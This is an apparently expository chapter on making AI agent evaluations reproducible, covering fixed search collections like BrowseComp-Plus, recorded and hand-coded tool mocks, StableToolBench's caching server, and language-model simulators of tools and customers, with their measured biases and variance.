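Research agents answer questions by searching the web repeatedly, so their results depend on the search engine as well as the model. The engine's index and ranking change constantly, and outsiders can't inspect either. A fixed collection of documents with its own search program removes this source of drift.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a collection for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. The original benchmark contains only questions and answers, so the researchers first had to find pages that support each answer. They gave the questions and answers to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the web and listed a page for each clue. They dropped 124 questions on which o3 failed and another 137 for which at least one page could not be downloaded. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours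 checking the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for missing evidence, and they approved 830.

A collection with only the right pages would make searching too easy. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model split each question into about seven simpler searches, sent these to Google and saved up to 100 results for each. These pages cover similar subjects but usually don't support the answer. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

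The search program, or retriever, returns five documents per search and shows the agent the first 512 tokens of each. Since every agent can use the same retriever on the same documents, testers can change the model and the retriever separately. The table gives the share of correct answers with each of two retrievers. BM25 is a traditional method that matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to match meaning.

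| Model | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

The better retriever raised every model's score by about 10 to 21 points and changed their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 but scored below both with the better retriever. These are 2025 models, but the problem is general. If two companies test agents with different search engines, the difference in scores may come from the engines. Even if they use the same engine, the ranking may not hold with a different one.

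Researchers can also use the labelled evidence to tell whether an agent fails at searching or at reasoning. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5% of questions correctly, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence. Qwen3-32B reached 83.3% with the evidence but only 10.4% when it had to search with the better retriever. It made fewer than one search per question on average, compared with about 22 for GPT-5.

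A small collection might favour some methods over others. To check, Chen and colleagues added general web pages, bringing the collection to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size. They concluded that the ranking of retrievers and agents did not change. But the better retriever's advantage shrank, from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B. They tested only two weak agents this way, so the result may not hold for strong ones.

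Later work uses much larger collections. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search methods for research agents, tests on a version of BrowseComp-Plus that pairs the questions with an independently built collection of 553 million web documents. This version keeps only the questions for which the collection contains evidence for every step. *CORE* also uses 232 questions with a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, so every agent searches the same pages as they stood on that date.

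A fixed collection leaves out several difficulties of real searching. It contains no pages newer than the day of copying, so it can't test whether an agent finds the latest news or notices that an older article is out of date. The ranking never changes, so an agent doesn't have to cope when a useful page drops far down the results. Nor does an agent meet dead links, which on the live web would force it to look for the same fact elsewhere. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, excludes the 137 questions whose pages the researchers could not download.

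## Recorded and hand-coded tool responses

Many tools change the data behind them, unlike a search over a fixed collection of documents. Testing with the shop's real refund tool would send a customer $64 in every successful trial. A tester therefore replaces it with a mock, which answers without contacting the real service. A deterministic mock always gives the same responses to the same sequence of calls. It can return a fixed reply, replay recorded responses from the real tool, or run a small program that tracks orders and refunds.

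The table shows how each would answer five calls in a row. The recording comes from a trial with one lookup and one refund of order A173, and the mock finds responses by tool name and arguments.

| Call | Fixed reply | Recording | Working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up A173 | $64 kettle, no refund | $64 kettle, no refund | $64 kettle, no refund |
| Refund $64 on A173 | Refund issued | Refund issued | Refund issued |
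| Look up A173 again | $64 kettle, no refund | $64 kettle, no refund | $64 kettle, refunded |
| Refund $64 on A173 again | Refund issued | Refund issued | Error: already refunded |
| Look up A98 | $64 kettle, no refund | Nothing recorded | Details of order A98 |

### What each kind of mock needs

A fixed reply takes a minute to write and works well for a tool whose answer never varies, such as one that confirms a notification. It fails when the answer should depend on what the agent did. If the agent looks up A98 by mistake, it still gets the kettle's details, so the mistake has no consequences. *Why AI Agents Need Simulated Environments* (Maoz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves a booking to 15 March. If the mock doesn't record that the date is now taken, the agent's next steps are based on false information. Maoz heads WireMock, which makes simulation software, and so has a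 commercial interest in the argument, but the last two refund calls in the table show the same problem.

Recording responses requires access to the real tool once and a program that saves each request with its response. The saved responses have the real tool's format, length and oddities, which hand-written ones often lack. But the recording covers only the requests made in the recorded trials.

Recordings are well suited to checking a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that saves every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run, so that a developer can replay some of these steps and run the others with new code. In one of the paper's six example incidents, a refund tool paid out an amount based on the order's identifier instead of its price. The test replays the model's faulty request, runs the repaired tool and checks that it blocks the refund.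 If the test also replayed the tool's old response, it would show the unsafe refund whatever the new code did.

To see how much such tests detect, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, while full replay caught none. Of the 141 changes the tests missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, for example because they affected code that never ran in that case. The other 31 altered only details that the tests were designed not to check. None of the missed changes let the unsafe action through, but each recording tests the code on only one input. The incidents were also small, and the researchers built them themselves, using a script in place of the model.

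*Chronicle* matches calls by their position in the sequence. The second lookup in a replay gets the second recorded response, whatever its arguments. If the recorded agent looked up order A173 and then A98, and a new agent does the reverse, its lookup of A98 would return the details of A173, and its lookup of A173 would return those of A98. The system raises an error if an agent calls a tool more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect a change in sequence. This matters little when a developer replays one known incident, but it makes the method risky for comparing agents that choose their own calls.

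A working program can remember earlier calls and answer ones that nobody anticipated. The refund tool could be a short program with three steps:

1. Find the order, or return "order not found".
2. Add up the earlier refunds on it, and return an error if the new one would bring the total above the price.
3. Save the refund and return a number from a simple counter.

The tools in τ-bench are programs of this type. Somebody has to write and maintain them, and they are only as accurate as the author's understanding of the real tool. Suppose the real refund tool accepts refunds after the 30-day limit and relies on the agent to enforce the policy. If the mock rejects late refunds, an agent that ignores the policy will look safer than it is. Similarly, if the mock stores only whether an order has had a refund, and not the amount, it will reject a second partial refund that the real tool would allow.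 A mock doesn't need to copy the whole production system, as Maoz points out, but it does need the rules that affect the agent's decisions.

### Calls that nobody recorded

The main difficulty with a recording is that a new agent may make a call that isn't in it. If each call matches the recording with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* calls in a trajectory match with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 95%, only 36% of 20-call trajectories match throughout (0.95²⁰ = 0.358). Raising that share to 90% would require *p* = 99.5%.

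Misses probably aren't independent. After one miss, the agent bases its next calls on a new result, which makes further misses more likely. For the same average match rate, more trajectories would then stay entirely within the recording than the formula predicts, but the rest would contain more misses.

Real match rates can be far below 95%. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on planning group trips, with ten tools and 253,533 recorded responses from services such as maps and ticket searches. Only 37.7% of GPT-5.1's calls matched a recording, compared with 66.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. GPT-5.1 made about 12 calls per task, of which roughly 8 missed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about 34, of which roughly 11 missed. Calls to travel tools are hard to match because an agent can describe the same place in many ways. Calls to a refund tool that takes only an order number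 and an amount should match more often.

The match rate also depends on how the mock compares requests. Exact matching treats any difference as a miss, even an extra space. Normalised matching first removes differences that don't affect the answer, for example by putting the arguments in a standard order and writing 64 and 64.00 the same way. Normalising helps because, as Yagubyan found, agents vary their arguments more than their choice of tools. Cheng and colleagues normalised arguments but still had misses from small differences in search radius or coordinate precision.

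Normalisation can also hide mistakes. If the mock treats "a173" and "A173" as the same order but the real tool rejects lower-case letters, an agent that sends "a173" will pass the test and fail in real use. If the mock rounds amounts to the nearest dollar, it will accept a refund of $64.40 for a $64 kettle. Designers should remove only the differences that the real tool ignores.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded calls to 993 real tools and built 5,144 tasks from the results. When a request isn't identical to a recorded one, a language model compares it with the most similar recordings. If the only difference is, say, a plural search term, the agent gets the recorded response. If the agent requests a different file format, the model writes a new response based on the recordings. If the meaning differs, the agent gets an error. The table covers 124,765 calls by one small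 model and 15 versions of it saved during training.

| Result of the comparison | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical request, recorded response | 33.1% |
| Equivalent request, recorded response | 18.4% |
| Minor difference, response written by the model | 13.8% |
| Different meaning, error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones, excluding calls that ended in an error. Of all calls, 51.5% got a real response.

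Even a perfect match can return the wrong answer if the data has changed since an earlier call. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. A cache (a store of saved responses) that matches only the tool's name and arguments would return the old text. The paper's system, which speeds up agent training, returns a saved result only if the whole sequence of earlier calls also matches. In the shop example, lookups before and after a refund would therefore have separate entries.

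Matching whole sequences makes misses more common, because one extra lookup at the start would leave every later call without a match. When comparing sequences, Kumar and colleagues reduce misses by ignoring calls to tools that someone has marked as read-only. On a miss, their system runs the unmatched calls in a real copy of the environment, which a benchmark that has only recordings can't do.

### What to return on a miss

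A mock without a matching response can return an error, which is simple and repeatable. Lu and colleagues argue that a call unlike any recorded one is unlikely to be necessary, because they built each task from a known trajectory. In failed trajectories, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from the recording, compared with 13.8% in successful ones. They conclude that the errors mostly affect calls that were wrong anyway. But the same pattern would appear if the errors caused the failures, so these figures can't confirm that conclusion. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the recording leaves out some valid ways to complete a task.

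Calling the real tool when no recording matches gives an authentic answer but brings back drift, and a refund call would move real money. Returning the most similar recording could give the agent another customer's order. A language model can write a plausible response so the trial can continue, but this adds invented data. The tester can also stop the trial and mark it invalid. But if one agent has more invalid trials than the other, their scores will cover different tasks, as happens when live websites block agents.

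### StableToolBench

ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, gave agents access to more than 16,000 real APIs, so its results depended on outside developers keeping those APIs running. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested the APIs with 16,464 calls written by a language model, and only 44.4% succeeded. About 26% failed because of errors in ToolBench's own documentation files, which the researchers later fixed. Most of the remaining 30% failed because the service was unreachable, had disappeared or changed, or refused access.

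Scores had fallen too. On one group of tasks, ToolLLaMA, a model trained for ToolBench, had a published pass rate of 57.0% with its best method, but Guo and colleagues measured 34.0%. The loss of tools was probably not the only cause. In three identical runs, another agent's pass rate varied from 46.5% to 55.0%, partly because the model that graded the tasks was unreliable. THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), the project's documentation, also reports faults in the code that ran ToolLLaMA. After the researchers fixed them, ToolLLaMA's average score on the new benchmark rose from 46.6% to 54.6% with the same method.

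StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the APIs. For each call, the server does the following:

1. It looks in a cache for a response to the same API with the same arguments.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API doesn't work, it asks GPT-4 Turbo to write a response, using the documentation and up to five recorded examples.
4. It saves the new response, real or invented, in the cache.

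By February 2024, the cache held 164,980 responses, 83% of them from the researchers' new experiments. Guo and colleagues also fixed the set of tasks. They had three language models judge which of the 1,100 original tasks were solvable and kept 765. A stronger model then graded the answers.

To test the server, they made 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools unavailable. Success rates on one group of tasks fell considerably without the server, but hardly changed when it supplied model-written responses in place of the disabled tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by four of the eight agents. "Single path" means the agent takes one step after another, and "search" means it can go back and try alternatives.

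| Agent | No tools disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, single path | 49.1 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, search | 68.1 | 70.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, single path | 60.8 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, search | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

With half the tools disabled, all eight agents scored within 1.9 points of their original results. Changing the version or temperature of the model that wrote the responses had a slightly larger effect, between 1.3 and 4.1 points. However, each agent ran only once per setting, and the published margins of error come from grading the same answers three times, so they don't measure how much an agent's results vary between runs.

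Steady scores also don't show that the invented responses were right. Guo and colleagues say that if a task asks about today's weather, the simulated tool only has to return a reasonable temperature. A grader that can't check the temperature may give an invented figure full credit. The experiment therefore shows that the server can substitute for missing tools without changing the average score, but not that the agents would have solved the same tasks with the real tools.

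The choice of grader mattered more than the disabled tools. In 2024, the researchers switched their grader to a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo because the old one graded inconsistently, and they regraded their runs from February. The score for GPT-4 Turbo with search fell from 73.2% to 60.6%, while the score for GPT-3.5 Turbo with search fell from 68.1% to 63.0%, which put GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead.

Researchers still use StableToolBench in 2026, but not always in the same form. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) uses all 765 tasks and compares its agents with one based on GPT-3.5. *ParaTool* (2026) also tests on the benchmark. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, use 330 tasks to compare data formats. With the standard format, their five open-weight configurations solved between 20.0% and 33.6% of the tasks.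 They didn't use the same grader for all models, which doesn't affect their comparison of formats but prevents ranking the models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Validity*, use 120 tasks to test methods for choosing tools.

THUNLP-MT also offers a newer version of the server. It uses a model from *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained to imitate more than 7,000 APIs. With its single-path method, ToolLLaMA scores 48.2% on the original server and 22.8% on the newer one. The grader also changed, so these scores don't show which server is harder. A StableToolBench score therefore means little unless the paper also names the server, the grader and the set of tasks.

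### How a recording can favour one agent

A recording works best for the agent that made it and for agents that make similar calls. The StableToolBench cache included calls from earlier runs of the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Guo and colleagues ran these versions again with the cache frozen, 96.5% to 97.0% of their calls matched cached ones. For two newer models, the rate was between 75.8% and 91.4%, depending on the method. If each call matched independently, about 54% of 20-call trajectories would stay within the cache at a 97% match rate, but fewer than 1% would at 75.8%.

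The total number of recordings is a poor predictor of how well they cover a new test. An intermediate version of the cache held 91.6% of the final entries but matched only about 35% of each agent's calls. The last 8.4% of entries accounted for most of the improvement in the match rate, probably because they came from recent runs on the same tasks.

Whether a lower match rate hurts an agent depends on what the agent receives when a call doesn't match the recording. Suppose two equally good agents each make 20 calls per task. They succeed on 80% of tasks if every call matches, but on 40% if any call misses and returns an error. Agent A made the recording, and 99% of its calls match. Agent B words its requests differently, and 95% match. A will then succeed on about 73% of tasks and B on about 54%, an 18-point difference due entirely to the recording.

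The same concern applies to *Firefly*, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explore the tools and generate the data, then trained a small model on the recorded tools. The small model solved 41.5% of the test tasks, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 42.2%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the small model may have learned to stay on recorded paths because it trained with the same mock. They report miss rates for the small model but not for the Claude models, so readers can't tell whether the mock put either at a disadvantage. The small model also improved on benchmarks with other tools, so it learned more than how to use one mock.

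If the cache grows during testing, results can also depend on the order in which agents are tested. Suppose agent A requests a courier's delivery status that isn't in the cache. The server calls the courier's service, gets a timeout and saves a model-written reply that the parcel is still on its way. When agent B makes the same request an hour later, the courier's service is working again, but B gets the invented reply. A third agent tested a week later starts with the responses cached for both A and B, so each agent has had a different environment even though the server's code hasn't changed.

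### Freezing, reporting and checking

The simplest way to prevent this is to freeze the cache before the first trial, as Cheng and colleagues do in *GroupTravelBench*. During testing, the system writes unmatched calls to a separate file and never adds the generated responses to the main cache. The researchers can later send those calls to the real services and publish a larger cache as a new version. Testers can also freeze StableToolBench's cache by turning off saving in its server settings.

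A frozen cache can still favor the arm whose trials filled it. To reduce this bias, a tester can collect responses before the freeze from equal numbers of practice trials by both arms, or from several models that aren't part of the comparison. Agents will still make calls that aren't in the cache, so the tester should report the misses for each arm, especially the share of calls that missed, the share of trials with at least one miss, and what the mock returned. If 3% of arm A's trials and 40% of arm B's contain a miss, a small difference in their scores is weak evidence about the agents.

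Dropping all trials with misses is likely to leave those where the agent behaved like the recorded one. A better check is to rerun both arms with a different response to misses and see whether the difference between them persists. Cheng and colleagues did a similar check on four agents, sending unmatched calls to the live services instead of to a language model. The average score for how well the plans suited the group changed by at most 0.07 points, on values between about 7 and 10.5. The average of the other scores changed by at most 0.55 percentage points.

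That result supports their way of handling misses, but it doesn't show that the recordings were still correct, because even in the live mode, any call that matched got its response from the cache. To find outdated recordings, a tester has to resend recorded requests to the real tool and compare the answers.

Such checks can run automatically, for example every week, on a random sample of the recorded responses. If 5% of a large set of recordings are out of date, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954). The comparison should separate changes in values from changes in how the tool works. A new delivery date is normal, but a renamed field or a new required argument means the mock no longer represents the tool.

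The check for a hand-coded refund tool has to test the rules as well as the format. A script can use the real tool to issue a refund on a test account, look up the order, try the same refund again and request a partial refund on another order. It then sends the same calls to the mock and compares each result. If the real tool now accepts something the mock rejects, the mock needs an update.

A correction made halfway through a comparison would give the two agents different tools, so the tester should either delay the update until the comparison has finished or rerun both agents with the new version.

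## Tools and users simulated by language models

Recorded responses don't cover new calls, and hand-coding a mock for every tool takes time. A language model given the documentation can instead simulate a tool and write a reply to any call, so one simulator can cover thousands of interfaces without an account on any of them. Cost can be another reason to simulate tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a model to simulate its tools because the live services charge above a certain level of use.

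Many benchmarks also use a model to simulate the customer, since people can't hold a new conversation for every trial. Whether it simulates a tool or a customer, the model can make mistakes, and its replies can differ from trial to trial.

### How a model plays a tool

Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, a guide to software for testing agents, describes a typical design. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

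1. The developer registers the refund tool with its name, description and arguments. An output schema lists the fields that every reply must contain, such as a refund number and a status. A short text gives the starting state: order A173 is a $64 kettle with no refund.
2. When the agent calls the tool, the program builds a prompt from the schemas, the call's arguments, the starting state, and earlier calls with their replies.
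3. The model writes a reply that has to fit the output schema.
4. The program saves the call and the reply. The lookup tool shares this history, so the model can see the refund when the agent looks up the order again.

The schema controls only the form of the reply, so a well-formed refund number passes even if the order doesn't exist. The history is limited to the last 20 calls by default, though testers can raise the limit. If the agent refunds the kettle and then makes 20 more calls, the prompt still contains the starting state but no longer the refund, so the model may approve a second one.

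### Where simulated tools go wrong

A simulator has to predict both the reply to a tool call and what the call changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 400 tool calls from 167 environments. It gave seven models the current data, the call and the tool's code, then compared their predictions with what the code actually produced. The models correctly left the data alone for 99% to 100% of the calls that changed nothing, but got the new data entirely right for only 10% to 23% of the calls that changed something. For calls that made five or more changes, the rate was about 3% to 12%.

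These figures somewhat understate how well models can simulate tools. Some fields, such as timestamps, get their values only when the code runs, so no model could have predicted them. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ran without extended reasoning. But they could read the tool's code, which a simulator working from documentation can't do.

On calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. An agent would not notice the error at that point, but if a simulator confirms a refund without recording it, the next lookup may contradict the confirmation.

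Simulators also invent records. According to *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), this is the main failure of simulators that rely on a prompt alone. If the lookup tool returns a second order that doesn't exist, the agent may offer to refund it, and every later turn builds on the error.

### MirrorAPI: training a model to imitate real tools

Simulators may also accept calls that the real tool would reject. Guo and colleagues tried to correct this and other errors with MirrorAPI, a small model they trained on the behaviour of real APIs.

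The training data for the simulated tools began with documentation from RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs. For each working API, a language model made up usage scenarios and wrote 200 calls, which the researchers sent to the real service. They discarded most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of missing or incorrect arguments. GPT-4o then removed replies that contradicted the documentation and wrote more examples, partly for APIs that had little data. This produced 95,272 training examples from 7,437 APIs. The filtering probably makes the simulated tools more reliable than real ones, which sometimes contradict their documentation.

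GPT-4o also rated the simulated replies from 1 to 10 for how well they followed the documentation and the request. "New" APIs did not appear in MirrorAPI's training, and "familiar" ones had the most training examples.

| Simulator | Valid calls, new APIs | Invalid calls, new APIs | Valid calls, familiar APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 | 6.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 2.99 | 1.71 | 3.33 |
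| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 8.28 | 8.76 |

The general models did very badly on invalid calls, probably because they returned plausible results where the real tool returned an error. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be stricter. MirrorAPI handled invalid calls well even for APIs outside its training set, but o1-preview did better on valid calls to those APIs. Training on thousands of APIs therefore helped less with new tools.

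Guo and colleagues also compared agents' scores with real and simulated tools. Many of StableToolBench's original APIs had disappeared, so they generated new tasks and kept 158 whose real tools still worked. Six agents, built from three models with two search methods each, attempted the tasks with the real tools and with tools simulated by GPT-4o and by MirrorAPI. For all six agents, the scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools. Scores with GPT-4o's simulated tools were clearly lower.

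This is good evidence that MirrorAPI can preserve average scores, though each agent ran only once and averages can be similar even when results on individual tasks differ. The test provides little evidence about outages, because the researchers removed tasks with unavailable tools and did not train MirrorAPI to imitate connection failures. Leaving out failures can affect a comparison between harnesses. With a version of MirrorAPI adapted to StableToolBench, GPT-4o solved 32.0% of tasks when it took one step after another and 30.9% when it could go back and try alternatives. Guo and colleagues suggest that going back helped less than they expected because fewer tools failed.

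### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, GPT-4 simulates the customer. It is given the conversation so far and a hidden instruction, such as to return a water bottle and keep messages brief, but it isn't shown the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 for the customer and 0 for the agent, so only the customer's messages were deliberately randomized. Simulating the customer cost $0.23 per retail task, and running the agent cost another $0.38.

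A simulated customer doesn't always follow its instructions. According to *AURA* (2025), a customer played by GPT-4o departed from them in 11 of 50 airline conversations, for example by volunteering information or leaving out details. In *VitaBench* (2025), two annotators rated the fidelity of the benchmark's own simulator at an average of 9.48 out of 10 over 100 conversations. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a high average rating is compatible with small errors in many conversations.

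To make simulated customers more reliable, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave them tools in their benchmark, τ²-bench. In its telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the phone instead of making up an answer. The customer's error rate was 16% in telecom, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in the retail tasks from τ-bench.

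*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) later found the opposite pattern. It had seven models play the customer in 375 τ²-bench tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. A model grader checked each conversation against several criteria drawn from the customer's instructions and failed it for a single violation. All seven models failed more often in telecom than in retail. The phone can't prevent errors if the model playing the customer doesn't use it, as in one conversation where Gemma-26B wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool.

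The table shows how the choice of customer affected the agent's score.

| Simulated customer | Agent's average score (%) | Conversations without a violation (%) | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | $0.015 |
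| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | $0.014 |

The scores differ by up to 15.2 points, although the agent never changed. Each customer attempted each task only once, but chance alone would produce an average spread of at most about 7 points among seven equivalent customers.

An agent can also score highly when the customer behaves incorrectly. Among successful conversations, 24.4% contained a violation by the customer. The most common was revealing information before the agent asked for it, such as opening with a name and phone number. This had little effect on the success rate, but in successful trials the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it did less work for the same score.

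### Simulated and human customers compared

A simulated customer can follow every instruction and still not behave like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%.

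The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people because they gave more details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Four models trained to imitate people or play roles gave lower success rates than real people did, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to realism.

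In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with a simulated customer and with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran the agent five times per task with the simulator, then chose 18 retail tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. This selection set the agent's average with the simulator at 50%, and its average with US participants was 45.2%. However, the gap at individual levels of difficulty averaged 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with people.

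The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Task selection can't easily explain the second gap. The agent's average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so chance would tend to raise later results on the 60% tasks, not lower them. However, each level contains only three tasks.

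The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not show that the agent works less well for some people than others.

The people in both studies were acting out a written task, and they made mistakes too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the people's mistakes may come from role-playing, since real customers know what they want without reading an instruction.

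### Whether a simulator favours related models

A simulator that helps every agent equally raises their scores but doesn't change the difference between them. A comparison becomes unfair if the simulator suits one agent better, for example because the same company made both models. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a way to measure such a preference in model judges, and the same calculation works for simulators. Let agent A and simulator *a* come from one family, and agent B and simulator *b* from another. Then

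preference = [score(A, *a*) − score(A, *b*)] − [score(B, *a*) − score(B, *b*)]

A positive result means the agents do relatively better with simulators from their own families. If one simulator is easier for all agents, that difference cancels out.

In *Claw-Eval* (2026), one model played both the customer and the judge. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent passed in all three trials.

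| Customer and judge | GPT-5.4 as agent | Gemini as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

The preference is (57.9 − 34.2) − (55.3 − 47.4) = 15.8 points for Gemini and GPT-5.4, 5.3 points for Claude and GPT-5.4, and −2.7 points for Claude and Gemini. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks. If there were 38, these figures equal six, two and minus one tasks, and the smaller two could easily be due to chance. Claude came first in every row, but GPT-5.4 took second place from Gemini when GPT-5.4 itself played the customer and judge. Because both roles changed together, the judge may have caused the effect.

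Other evidence points against a general preference. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) paired three simulated users with four assistants that offer help unasked. As the simulated user, Claude accepted 49.5% of the Claude assistant's proposals, while GPT-5 mini and Qwen each accepted about 80%. The assistants' ranking was the same with all three users.

A user simulator's bias towards certain agents can be hard to detect from the conversations alone. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), simulators altered to favour certain agents substantially changed those agents' scores and ranks, while the results of automatic checks on the conversations barely changed. A safer check is to repeat the comparison with simulators from two or more model families, including one unrelated to either agent.

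### Measuring the variation a simulator adds

A tester can estimate how much a simulator's sampling affects results by repeating trials with the simulator's seed fixed, then changing the seed. This only works if the simulator is served deterministically.

1. Choose one task and one simulator seed, and run ten trials in which only the agent's sampling varies.
2. Repeat this with nine other simulator seeds.
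3. Compare the variation among trials that share a seed with the variation between the seeds' average success rates.

If *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *s* is the simulator's seed, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *s*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *s*])

The first part is the average variance with the seed fixed, and the second is the variance that comes from changing it. Suppose the customer gives the order number clearly with half of the seeds, and the refund agent succeeds 90% of the time with those seeds and 50% with the others. The overall success rate is 70%, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With the seed fixed, the variance is 0.09 for the easy seeds and 0.25 for the hard ones, or 0.17 on average. The remaining 0.04, about 19% of the total, comes from changing the simulator's seed.

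In a real experiment, the seeds' averages also vary by chance, because each is based on only ten trials. In this example, their expected variance would be 0.04 + 0.17/10 = 0.057. The tester should therefore subtract a tenth of the average fixed-seed variance from the variance of the averages before calculating the simulator's share.

Even with a fixed seed, the simulated customer may answer differently if the agent words a question differently. The calculation counts this variation under the first part, so the second part is a conservative estimate of the simulator's influence. The second part also excludes the effect of choosing a different simulator model, which can be much larger and which more trials with the same model will not reveal.

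*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses a single seed throughout for both agent and customer. Testing this way can't measure the variance between seeds. In the refund example, the measured success rate would be near 90% or near 50%, depending on the seed, rather than the true 70%.

Both arms of a comparison can use the same seeds. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), this reduces the uncertainty of the difference between them when a seed affects both in the same direction. That effect may be weak in conversations, because two agents soon send different messages and get different replies.

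### Making simulators more dependable

Running a pinned version of an open-weight model keeps the simulator from changing between evaluations, though it doesn't correct the mistakes the model already makes. An open-weight model isn't necessarily worse than a hosted one at simulating a customer. In Jain and Sandhu's test, Gemma-31B avoided violations nearly as often as the best hosted model, at less than a third of the cost.

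Saving replies, as StableToolBench does, helps with simulated tools, but a made-up order would stay in the cache until someone noticed it. Saved replies are much less useful for simulated customers, because two conversations rarely match word for word.

A scripted customer removes sampling. It might answer a question about the order number with "A173" and a request for confirmation with "yes". But it can't respond sensibly to unforeseen questions, and an agent may fail only because its wording didn't match the script. A compromise is to let a program decide which facts the customer may reveal and use a model only to phrase them. This would directly address early disclosure, though the phrasing would still vary.

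Rules can also check what a simulator writes. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, a separate record holds every fact about the environment. Only a tool call with permission to create a fact can add one, and the tools' replies must agree with the record. But a model maintains the record, so errors are still possible. Ordinary code is more dependable where the rule is simple. Jain and Sandhu used code to check whether the simulated customer had made the required changes to the phone. The code found omissions in 54 of 658 telecom conversations, including 23 in which the model grader had found no violation.

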